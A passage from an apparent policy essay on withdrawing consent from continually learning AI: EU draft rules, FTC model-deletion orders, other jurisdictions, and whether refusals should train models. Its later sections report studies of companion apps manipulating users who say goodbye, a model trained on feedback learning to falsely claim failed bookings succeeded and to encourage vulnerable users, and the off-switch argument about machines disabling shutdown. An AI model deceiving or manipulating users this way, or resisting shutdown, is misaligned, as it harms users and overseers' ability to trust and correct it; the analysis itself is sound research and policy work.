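| Training without consent | Possible under legitimate interest, but disputed | The GDPR would name AI as a potential legitimate interest | The GDPR would allow AI training under legitimate interest |
| Right to object | Needs reasons, and the company can sometimes refuse | Unconditional | The existing Article 21 right |
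| Health and other sensitive data | Banned unless an exception applies | A new exception where removal is not feasible | A narrow exception for data that ends up in the training set incidentally |

Under the Commission's version, the 30-day user could stop the training without explaining her illness, and the operator could not refuse, while under the Council's version she would still have to give reasons. Neither kind of objection would by itself change a model the operator had already trained.

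Readers of the Council's text disagree about how much it would change. The privacy group noyb (2026), in *AI*, calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that it would automatically give companies an overriding interest in using people's data for AI. The group adds that the text's references to Article 21 and to companies' general duties are not real safeguards, because both would apply anyway.

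Cornelißen reads the article differently, arguing that the test that weighs a company's interests against people's rights would remain because it is part of the legal basis the article refers to. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, likewise describes a right to object under the existing basis, but calls that basis shaky. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, says the changes clarify the lawful ground for using the data and the need for safeguards.

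"Automatically" therefore seems too strong. But a company would probably find it easier to argue that its interest should prevail if the GDPR explicitly mentioned AI training, which is a more modest version of noyb's fear. EDRi (2026), a digital-rights network, similarly warned that people could read the Commission's draft as presuming that extensive reuse of data is legal, and that the draft could make the right to object ineffective.

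noyb is right about objections to companies that rely on legitimate interest, since Article 21 already covers them. But according to Cornelißen, the Council's text would apply the right to object to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. People whose data a company uses on another basis, such as a contract, would then gain a right to object that they currently lack under Article 21.

The Council's rules on sensitive data would also affect the 30-day user. Cornelißen explains that a company could not deliberately collect such data under the exception and would have to delete any it found. If deletion were technically impossible, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Filtering out information about her illness would then count as a legal remedy, but only if the company could not delete that information.

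The draft has other weaknesses. *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus* summarises a February 2026 joint opinion in which the EDPB and the EU's own data-protection supervisor said that the law does not need a special provision on legitimate interest for AI, and that any such provision should be clearer about the right to object. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, criticises the Commission's proposal for not defining the "operation" of AI. In a continually learning system, operating the model and collecting its next training data are largely the same activity, so a loose definition could cover almost everything a user does.

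None of this is law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced only a negotiating position, and talks cannot begin until the European Parliament has its own. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments in Parliament, which Rudl expects to settle its position in February 2027. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a draft from two parliamentary committees largely preserved people's existing rights. But in October, Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) found the political camps in Parliament still far apart. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a text, a user who objects to training under legitimate interest has only the conditional right in Article 21, plus any opt-out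 the company chooses to offer.

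## Orders to delete data and models in the United States and elsewhere

European law lets a person start the process by making a request about her own data. The United States has no comparable general federal privacy law, and its harshest remedy applies only when a company has done something wrong. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has made several companies destroy models built with data they should not have had or used. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, after the older rule that wrongdoers must give up, or disgorge, their profits.

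According to the law firm Mintz, the FTC first used the remedy in 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected data from Facebook users. The company had to delete any algorithms that came even partly from that data. Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, traced this authority to the FTC's power to order relief reasonably tailored to a violation. But most FTC cases end in settlements, and the lawyers Gesser, Rubin and Gressel point out that the FTC can often get terms in a settlement that a court might not impose. A company that fought such an order might therefore win.

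### What four companies had to delete

In 2021, the FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, had broken two promises to its users. The company had said it would not use facial recognition on their photos unless they turned it on, but for most users it was on automatically, and they could not turn it off until April 2019. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but until at least October 2019 it had deleted none. It had used millions of faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition, including a version that it sold to businesses.

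The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave Everalbum 30 days to delete the photos of people who had left its Ever app. The company had 90 days to delete the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric information from the app's users. It had to confirm each deletion in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. The FTC could also demand records, interview staff and pose as a customer. Those powers matter because nobody can prove from a model's weights alone whose data went into it.

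The public has much less information. In a letter to the World Privacy Forum, the FTC (2021) agreed to publish Everalbum's compliance report, with trade secrets removed. The company, by then renamed Paravision, stated in the report that it had confirmed the deletions on time and had not used data from Ever to train the technology it was selling. If so, it had presumably already replaced the models in the FTC's complaint, and destroying them may have cost it little. It paid no fine, because the law did not let the FTC seek one for a first offence of this kind.

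The next case concerned parental consent. Kurbo, a weight-loss app owned by WW (formerly Weight Watchers), accepted children as young as eight. Companies need a parent's consent to collect personal information from children under 13, but the FTC alleged that Kurbo's sign-up process encouraged children to lie about their age. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13 and kept their access. In 2022, WW agreed to pay $1.5 million and delete the children's data unless their parents consented to WW keeping it. It also had to destroy any models built with illegally collected data. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) quotes the 90-day deadline and the requirement for a sworn statement.

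From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores to look for suspected shoplifters, without telling its shoppers. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches. Staff followed innocent people around, searched them or called the police. The 2023 settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them, and to tell other companies to delete theirs. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI governance and biometric privacy takeaways from the FTC's Rite Aid settlement*, Rite Aid must confirm its own deletions in writing, and its chief executive must certify every year that it is following the order. The shoppers had no account to close or setting to change, so an outside order was probably the only way to get their faces out of the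 system.

Amazon's case most resembles that of the 30-day user, because it concerned people who had asked for deletion. Amazon repeatedly assured users of its voice assistant, Alexa, that they could delete their recordings and location data. The FTC alleged in 2023 that Amazon kept some of this data for years and used it to improve Alexa's algorithm. Even when parents asked Amazon to delete their children's recordings, it left transcripts in some of its databases.

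The Justice Department confirmed that a federal court approved an order under which Amazon paid $25 million. The order, the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), requires Amazon to honour deletion requests and forbids it to use the deleted data to create or improve any "data product", which includes models. But the same clause lets Amazon keep using any data product it made before it processed the deletion. If Amazon had wrongly kept someone's recordings and trained a model on them, the recordings were therefore deleted but the model stayed the same. Recordings that Amazon cannot reasonably link to other personal information mostly fall outside the order.

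Many chatbot companies already make the same promise, which applies only to the future, but Amazon can be penalised for breaking it. The clause is lenient for a system that keeps learning, because every new version of Alexa can build on the old one.

### What the FTC has done since 2025

An FTC official once called deletion orders a "significant part" of the agency's AI enforcement strategy, according to IAPP's *Algorithm disgorgement 'significant part' of FTC's AI enforcement strategy*. The agency is now more reluctant. In March 2026, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people see deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he added that all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, note that neither the FTC's settlement with the dating service OkCupid nor its $10 million settlement with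 Disney required deletion.

The OkCupid case still led Clarifai, a facial-recognition company, to delete some models. In 2014, OkCupid had violated its own privacy policy by giving Clarifai about three million users' photos. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai certified to the FTC in April that it had deleted the photos and the models it had trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing. These users, most of whom had probably never heard of Clarifai, thus got a fuller removal than Alexa's users did. The timing suggests that attention from the FTC and Congress can prompt deletion even without an order.

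The FTC still seeks to have companies delete data. In January 2026 it finalised a 20-year order against General Motors that the previous administration had proposed (Swift, 2026, *GM order hints at US FTC focus on geolocation data, data-use limits*). Consumer Reports says the proposal required GM to delete driving and location data it had collected without proper consent, unless drivers now agreed. A proposed settlement with the data broker Kochava would require similar treatment of sensitive location data when nobody has confirmed consent, but Kochava could make the data non-sensitive instead of deleting it, and the settlement would last only ten years (Proskauer, 2026, *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat*).

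The FTC has also become more cautious about acting against AI products generally. In late 2025 it cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service. That order did not involve deleting a model, but Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* (2025) interprets the reversal as a sign that the agency will want evidence of harm to consumers before it calls an AI product unfair. The FTC can still order a company to delete a model, but a company that mishandles withdrawals has less reason to fear such an order than it did in 2023.

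### What Californians can ask for

Some American states give people rights that don't depend on proving wrongdoing. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets a resident ask a business to delete personal information it collected from her. If the 30-day user lives in California, this right covers her own chats but not what her sister typed about her. The business can refuse in some cases, such as when it needs the data for internal uses she would reasonably expect.

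A California amendment that took effect in 2025 makes clear that personal information can exist inside an AI system that can output it. This brings the state close to the European position on models that can repeat a fact about someone. But the amendment does not specify how a company should delete information from a model or when it must retrain.

California's opt-out stops a business from selling personal information or sharing it for targeted advertising, so it does not stop a chatbot company from training its own model on its users' chats. People can separately limit the use of sensitive information such as health data, but the exceptions include improving the service, which is how companies describe training.

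Even the deletion right is difficult to enforce. The research project Knowing Machines has been sending requests to companies that offer generative AI. Its *Can I remove my personal data from GenAI training datasets?*, last updated in February 2025, answers "probably not". Companies responded inconsistently and often asked for more information about the request and the person making it. In *Forget Me Not?* (2026), Hutson, Whitney and Conrad attribute part of the problem to legislators having written these laws with databases in mind, where a company can find and remove a record.

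### When a court makes a company keep deleted chats

A legal duty can also prevent deletion. Even the Everalbum order let the company keep material that it needed to preserve for a lawsuit.

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all the output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that ChatGPT users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers, which were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be especially likely to delete their chats. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, but a district judge upheld the order in June. Business customers were exempt if they used ChatGPT Enterprise or had agreements under which OpenAI stores nothing.

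OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, after four and a half months, although it still had to keep those it had already saved. During those months, a user could delete a conversation about her illness and reasonably believe that it would soon be gone, even though OpenAI was required to retain it. The order required OpenAI to preserve the chats as evidence and gave it no new permission to train on them, so it prevented the deletion of stored records, the second aim of withdrawal, without affecting the other aims.

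The publishers had a fair point that logs without the deleted chats could mislead, as a drug trial could if it left out the patients who dropped out. Preserving a random 1% of deleted chats would have solved much of this problem while letting the other 99% be deleted. Almost none of the people affected had anything to do with the lawsuit, and they had no practical way to contest the order.

### China, South Korea and Brazil

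China has some of the most specific rules on what users type into AI systems. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services forbid providers to keep identifiable inputs and usage records unlawfully, and require them to handle deletion requests promptly. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for human-like services, such as companion chatbots, that would bar providers from training on users' interactions without the users' separate consent, unless other laws allowed it. Users could delete their chat histories, and an emotional-companionship service would have to stop promptly when a user asked to leave.

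China's general privacy law also covers data that is technically difficult to delete. A company must stop doing anything with such data except storing and protecting it. Read literally, this rule could require a company to take a model out of service because the model can reveal the 30-day user's illness. The company would reply that a model is not a record of her data, and the law does not settle whether it is.

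South Korea's privacy regulator issued guidance on generative AI in August 2025. Under that guidance, a company needs a separate justification to train on data it already holds about its users, and the justification depends partly on how closely the training relates to the reason the company collected the data. Earlier that year, the regulator found that Kakao Pay had sent Alipay data on about 40 million people without their consent, and that Alipay had used it to build a model that scored how likely customers were to have enough money to pay. The regulator fined Kakao Pay and ordered Alipay to destroy the model, a remedy already used in the United States.

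In July 2024, Brazil's data-protection authority suspended Meta's plan to train AI on Brazilians' posts before the training could go ahead, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day Meta failed to comply. It objected to Meta's legal basis, the use of children's data and the obstacles facing people who wanted to opt out. It lifted the suspension at the end of August, after Meta agreed to notify people, simplify the objection form, open it to non-users and exclude under-18s' data. Brazilians still had to opt out, but they could do so before Meta used their posts, which is more useful than a right to complain after a model has been trained.

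### Whether destroying a model protects someone who leaves

Destroying a model removes a person's influence more thoroughly than any unlearning method, as long as the company also destroys its copies and later versions. The person doesn't have to prove that the model retains information about her, and nobody has to calculate how her data changed it. Gesser and colleagues also consider destruction a strong deterrent, because a complex model can take years and millions of dollars to build.

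But such an order remedies a company's misconduct, and the company may not have wronged the 30-day user. If she validly agreed to training and the operator stopped using her chats when she withdrew, the FTC would have no obvious reason to act. She also cannot order the destruction herself. She can complain to the FTC, which decides whether to bring a case and may settle for less, as it did with Amazon.

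Model deletion also comes late. Everalbum was still keeping former users' photos in October 2019, and its deadline for destroying the models was in August 2021. A system updated every five hours would have gone through more than 3,000 versions in that time.

Continual learning also makes model deletion a more drastic remedy. If an operator wrongly trains on one person's chats on the first day, every later checkpoint is a model developed "in part" with her data. By day 60 there would be 288 such checkpoints, built mostly from the behaviour of people who had no objection. A regulator would understandably be reluctant to order them all destroyed over one person's chats. Hutson and colleagues argue that the remedy should match the seriousness of the violation, with targeted unlearning for some cases and destruction for the worst. That is sensible, although unlearning is harder to verify than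 destruction. The choice is easier if the operator has kept a base model that never learned from users.

The American approach has another weakness. The cases against Everalbum and Amazon rested largely on broken promises, so a company can reduce its risk by promising less. If it tells people plainly that its models will keep what they have learned, it does not deceive them by keeping it. This warning is better than a false assurance, but people who leave are no better protected, and the FTC has fewer promises to hold the company to.

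## Whether refusals and departures should be used to retrain

Deletion orders mostly cover data that a company collected before a person left, not what it learns from the departure. By day 60, the 30-day user has rejected many suggestions, opted out of training and closed her account, and the operator probably has a record of all three. Each record is a noncompliance signal, meaning a record of a person refusing, rejecting, ignoring, objecting, cancelling or leaving. The fifth aim of withdrawal, no training on the withdrawal itself, clearly covers her opt-out and her closed account. It is less clear that this aim should cover the suggestions she rejected in her first month, when she was still taking part.

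### What people expect when they refuse

A programmer who rejects a code suggestion expects the software to guess better next time, and might be annoyed if it didn't. She may not realise that her rejection also changes the suggestions other users see, but few people would mind that. Unless she has opted out, training on the rejection serves much the same purpose she had in making it.

Someone who taps "no" when an app asks to train on her chats expects the app to remember her answer, so the operator has to store it. But the operator could also study thousands of refusals to learn which wording or time of day gets the most people to agree. Her refusal would then help the operator get consent from other people, or from her a week later.

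A person who objects to training expects only the staff who handle such requests to see her objection. Her reasons might mention an illness, and if the operator trained on them, it would teach the model the fact she wanted to keep out of it.

People who cancel usually know that companies count cancellations, and some willingly fill in a form about why they are leaving. They would expect the company to notice if many customers left after a bad update, but not to use their cancellations to train the assistant to talk the next customer out of leaving.

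Protesters want the company to notice them. People who boycott a service hope the company will count them and change something. People who deliberately supply false data want the model to learn something wrong. They can't reasonably expect the company to leave that data in the training set, since a few of them could spoil the model for everyone. The company has less excuse for training a system to recognise protesters so that their next protest fails.

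People who reject a suggestion normally want the assistant to improve, which is unusual among refusals. Most other refusals are about whether to take part at all. The operator usually wants people to take part, so what it learns from those refusals can easily work against them.

### Why refusals are worth learning from

An operator that ignored every refusal would learn only from willing users, and might never fix what drove the others away. A person who finds a companion chatbot upsetting may never complain. Her last conversation and her failure to return may be the only evidence that something went wrong. For a similar reason, drug regulators keep the records of patients who quit a trial.

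People who refuse can also benefit when a system is trained on their refusals. After Jackson and colleagues trained Tab on rejections, it made 21% fewer suggestions, which presumably meant fewer interruptions for the programmers who had been rejecting most of them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues more generally that a machine can do its job better by letting people stop it. The paper responds to the worry that a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the goal while it is off. Its solution is to give the machine the goal of benefiting the human, but leave it unsure what would benefit her.

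In their game, a robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount, U, to a human. She knows U, but the robot does not. The robot can act at once, which gives her U, or switch itself off, which gives her 0. It can also propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example of Russell's in which an AI assistant, Rob, must decide whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob estimates that the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60% chance of saying yes, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and gets 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average.

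In general, the robot's gain from waiting is:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

- π(U) is the chance that the human allows an action worth U to her.
- E means the average over all the values that the robot thinks U might have.
- max(E[U], 0) is the best the robot can do without asking, by acting if the average is positive and switching itself off if it isn't.

For the hotel, Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. If Alice is rational, she allows the action only when U is at least 0, so her refusal saves Rob from a mistake. Waiting therefore keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0. This means Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever Rob thinks the action could be good or bad.

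### What the off-switch argument assumes

The argument depends on the human usually being right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve, they show that the gain from waiting has two parts:

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction)

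- σ² measures how uncertain the robot is.
- π′(U) is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value to her rises.
- μ is the robot's average estimate of U.
- P(correction) is the chance that the human overrules what the robot would have done by itself.

If she pressed the switch at random, π′ would be 0 and only the loss from her corrections would remain, so the robot would do better without her.

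Even rare errors can matter when the machine is already confident. In another version of the hotel example, Rob thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking her first has an expected value of 40.5. Neth points out that Rob might mishear her answer. If Rob hears the opposite of what she said 2% of the time, the expected value of asking falls to about 39.7, so Rob should book without asking. A commercial system can misread its users much more often, particularly if it counts ten seconds of silence as a refusal.

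The robot also has to stay uncertain, because its reason to wait shrinks as its uncertainty, σ², does. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. A system that has trained on millions of refusals may become confident about what people want, which would weaken its reason to heed the next refusal. Its designers can't solve this by making it as uncertain as possible, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that too much uncertainty makes the robot less useful.

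In the game, the human and robot interact only once, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources and then decide for itself. A continually learning system has many such sources, including its other users.

The biggest difference between the game and a business is the goal. The robot has no interests apart from the human's, so it loses nothing when she stops it from doing something bad for her. A company loses money when a customer cancels, even if cancelling is good for her. If the company rewards its model for keeping customers, the result no longer applies. Neth adds that a system might have an incentive to change people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy, and a working off switch would not solve that problem.

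Even if all the assumptions hold, a refusal helps because the robot obeys it. The argument therefore supports stopping when someone refuses and treating the refusal as evidence of what that person wants. It doesn't show that an operator may keep the refusal and use it to train a model for other people.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong tried to keep interruptions from affecting what a machine learns. If a machine loses reward whenever someone interrupts it, it may learn to avoid interruptions. They found conditions under which some learning methods reach the same behaviour they would have reached without interruptions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe this work as complementary to their own, and each approach seems suited to a different kind of refusal. An operator can treat a rejected suggestion as information about the suggestion, while making sure that opting out neither raises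 nor lowers the model's reward.

### When a model learns to prevent refusals

If an operator trains on people's objections to training, nobody can object without giving it more training data. Saying nothing doesn't prevent training either, because most companies train on user data by default. An operator can defend counting objections, just as election officials count the people who stay at home without treating them as voters. But that doesn't justify using what a person wrote in her objection, or how she behaved while making it, to build the product she was objecting to.

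Rewarding a model for fewer refusals is also risky in practice, because the model can earn the same reward by making better suggestions, making fewer suggestions, or making refusal tiring or embarrassing.

At least one company has trained on people's departures. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe doing this at Chai, a companion app, in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*. They labelled the last reply or two before a user stopped talking as unengaging and the earlier ones as engaging, then trained a small model to predict the label. They left the chatbot's own weights unchanged, but had it generate four possible replies to each message and used the small model to pick the one it predicted was most likely to keep the user talking.

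The researchers also trained the small model to predict whether a user would press a button to get a different reply, which is much like rejecting a suggestion. They tested each approach on a separate group of new users for 30 days and compared it with the chatbot alone:

| The small model picked replies that users would probably | Change in average conversation length | Change in share of users active on day 30 |
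|---|---|---|
| Answer | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Accept without asking for another | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Answer and accept | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Learning from departures made conversations much longer, but learning from rejected replies improved user retention about twice as much. One likely reason is that users who ask for another reply are unhappy with the one they got, whereas users can end a conversation for unrelated reasons, such as going to bed. Irvine and colleagues' label does not distinguish these users from those who leave because they are dissatisfied. The researchers also measured only how much people used the app, and some users who kept coming back may have wished they didn't.

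De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond to goodbyes in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They had the AI model GPT-4o play a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then send a farewell. They did this 200 times with each of six apps, and two of the researchers judged whether the companion's answer was manipulative. Some companions implied that the user was leaving too soon or would hurt the companion by going, and others hinted at something the user would miss.

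The researchers found such tactics in 59% of PolyBuzz's answers, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4%. They found none in the answers from the sixth app, Flourish, a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation. A companion app can therefore let people leave without using these tactics.

The tactics kept people in the conversation longer in an experiment with 1,161 participants. They each talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and could then leave or stay. Those who got an ordinary farewell sent another 0.23 messages on average and left after 16 seconds. When the chatbot answered that it wanted to say one more thing before they went, they sent another 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. Enjoyment did not explain the difference. The researchers also read 250 conversations that had continued after a manipulative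 answer, and in about three-quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving.

A company that measured only engagement would count those extra messages as a success, and it might not lose users over them later. In a separate experiment, clingy and coercive answers made people more inclined to stop using an app. The promise of one more thing to say, which had kept people longest, did not have this effect, so it was also among the least risky tactics for the company.

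De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether the apps' behaviour came from training, developers' instructions or something else. Their study shows that companies have an incentive and an easy way to delay goodbyes, but not that any model learned to do so from people leaving. Chai had trained on departures, yet its app used these tactics least often of the five that used them. That is only weak evidence that such training is harmless, because the company may have changed its system in the two years between its paper and the audit.

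In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues provide more direct evidence about learning. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on positive and negative ratings from other AI models simulating users. In one test, the model had to make bookings, such as flights, with a tool that returned an error. The simulated users couldn't see the tool, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted a problem. It learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that they might not want to travel after all. A real traveller who was told a flight was booked would discover the error at the airport, long after giving the rating that rewarded the model.

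In another test, simulated users told the assistant about harmful urges, such as wanting to take drugs. When only 2% of them gave good ratings for encouragement, the assistant learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while giving sensible advice to nearly everyone else. An operator that looked only at averages would probably miss this.

The researchers' attempts to prevent such behaviour had mixed results. They added ordinary safety examples, as much as 75% of the training data in some runs, but this did little to reduce the harmful encouragement. It did improve the model's scores on standard safety tests, which could give an operator false confidence. When they removed conversations that another AI model judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings and instead steered more users away from making them.

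A bad rating is a kind of refusal, so the booking test shows a model learning to prevent a refusal without fixing its cause. It does not show a model learning from objections or closed accounts, because its simulated users produced neither. None of the experiments involved real users. But Williams and colleagues' method works on any signal people give in response to a model's behaviour, and there is no obvious reason why departures would be safer to train on.

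### Limits on reuse and on asking again

CNIL already prohibits one kind of learning from refusals, because its rule lets a company use the extra information in a person's request only to handle that request. If the 30-day user sends a copy of the chat about her illness so that the operator can find and delete the original, the operator may not train on the copy.

This rule covers the extra information but not the fact that she objected, or the pages she visited on the way to the form. Extending the rule to these records would be reasonable, because she produced them only by using a right. The operator could still keep a note of her objection to honour it.

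The position that EU governments agreed in October 2026 would also require websites to wait four months before asking someone who has refused cookies to reconsider, Cornelißen and Rijo report. The Commission had proposed six months. According to Cornelißen, the four-month wait would apply to requests for the same purpose, and people would have to be able to refuse with one click.

Making a site wait between requests protects an unwilling person even if every request is polite and honest. Suppose that each time she sees a request, there is a 5% chance she taps "yes" by mistake or because she is tired of being asked. If the site asks every week, there is about a 93% chance that she will have agreed within a year. If it has to wait four months between requests, it can ask her three times in that year, and the chance falls to about 14%.

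The proposal concerns cookies, so it would not stop a chatbot from asking every day for permission to train on someone's conversations. It is also not yet law, and member states would have 24 months to write it into national legislation. The governments rejected the Commission's proposed browser signal, which would have let people refuse once instead of on every site. An AI company could still voluntarily adopt the four-month wait for its own requests. This would be especially useful if the company trained on people's answers, because each extra request would otherwise give it another example to learn from.

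### Narrower ways to use a refusal

The most cautious option is to use a refusal only to stop further processing of the person's data. The operator would store a short record that the 30-day user had opted out and check it before each training run. CNIL has suggested a list of people whose data companies should not collect, which would work in much the same way. This option suits an objection or a declined request because it does only what the person asked.

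Suppression alone is too strict for cancellations. If thousands of people left because an update upset them, an operator that could not look at those departures might release something worse the following month.

Staff could instead monitor the total number of departures and, if it rises after an update, try to find out why. They can distinguish customers who left over a price rise from those who left because the chatbot was cruel, whereas a reward based on departures would be the same for both. They can also recognize a protest as a complaint, which a training program would process as more data. When people close their accounts, the company could ask an optional question about why they are leaving and promise not to train on the answers.

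Human review can still become a slow kind of training. Chai kept more of its users by selecting among its chatbot's replies, without changing the model's weights, and a company can select among versions of a model in the same way. Suppose it tests three versions. An ordinary one loses 3% of its users in a month, a faulty one loses 6%, and one that makes people feel guilty about leaving loses 2%. If the company always releases the version with the fewest departures, it will release the one that relies on guilt. If it uses departures only to reject versions that lose more than 4%, it will reject the faulty one and have to choose between the other two on other grounds. It is therefore safer to use departures to reject a version than to choose one.

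An operator could also let refusals change the model, but only by making it do less. The model might make fewer suggestions, send fewer notifications or ask for less data, but it could not respond to a refusal by becoming more persistent. Tab's training came close to following this rule, since each rejection pushed the model towards showing nothing. The rule would forbid both making users feel guilty for leaving and asking them for consent every week.

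Taken literally, the rule would eventually stop a useful assistant from making suggestions. Under Tab's simplified reward, a suggestion that people accept 60% of the time has an average reward of +0.35. If the operator ignored acceptances and trained only on the 40% of cases where people rejected it, the average would be −0.10, and the model would stop making a suggestion that most people wanted. The operator could avoid this by letting acceptances cancel out rejections without ever making the model more active than it was before. Or it could record each person's rejections in a note that she can delete and that affects only her own assistant.

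"Less" also needs a careful definition. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiments did less when it steered people away from booking, and it told them less when it left out the error. This kind of rule works for things that impose on people, such as interruptions and requests for their data, but it should not let an assistant withhold bad news because people dislike hearing it.
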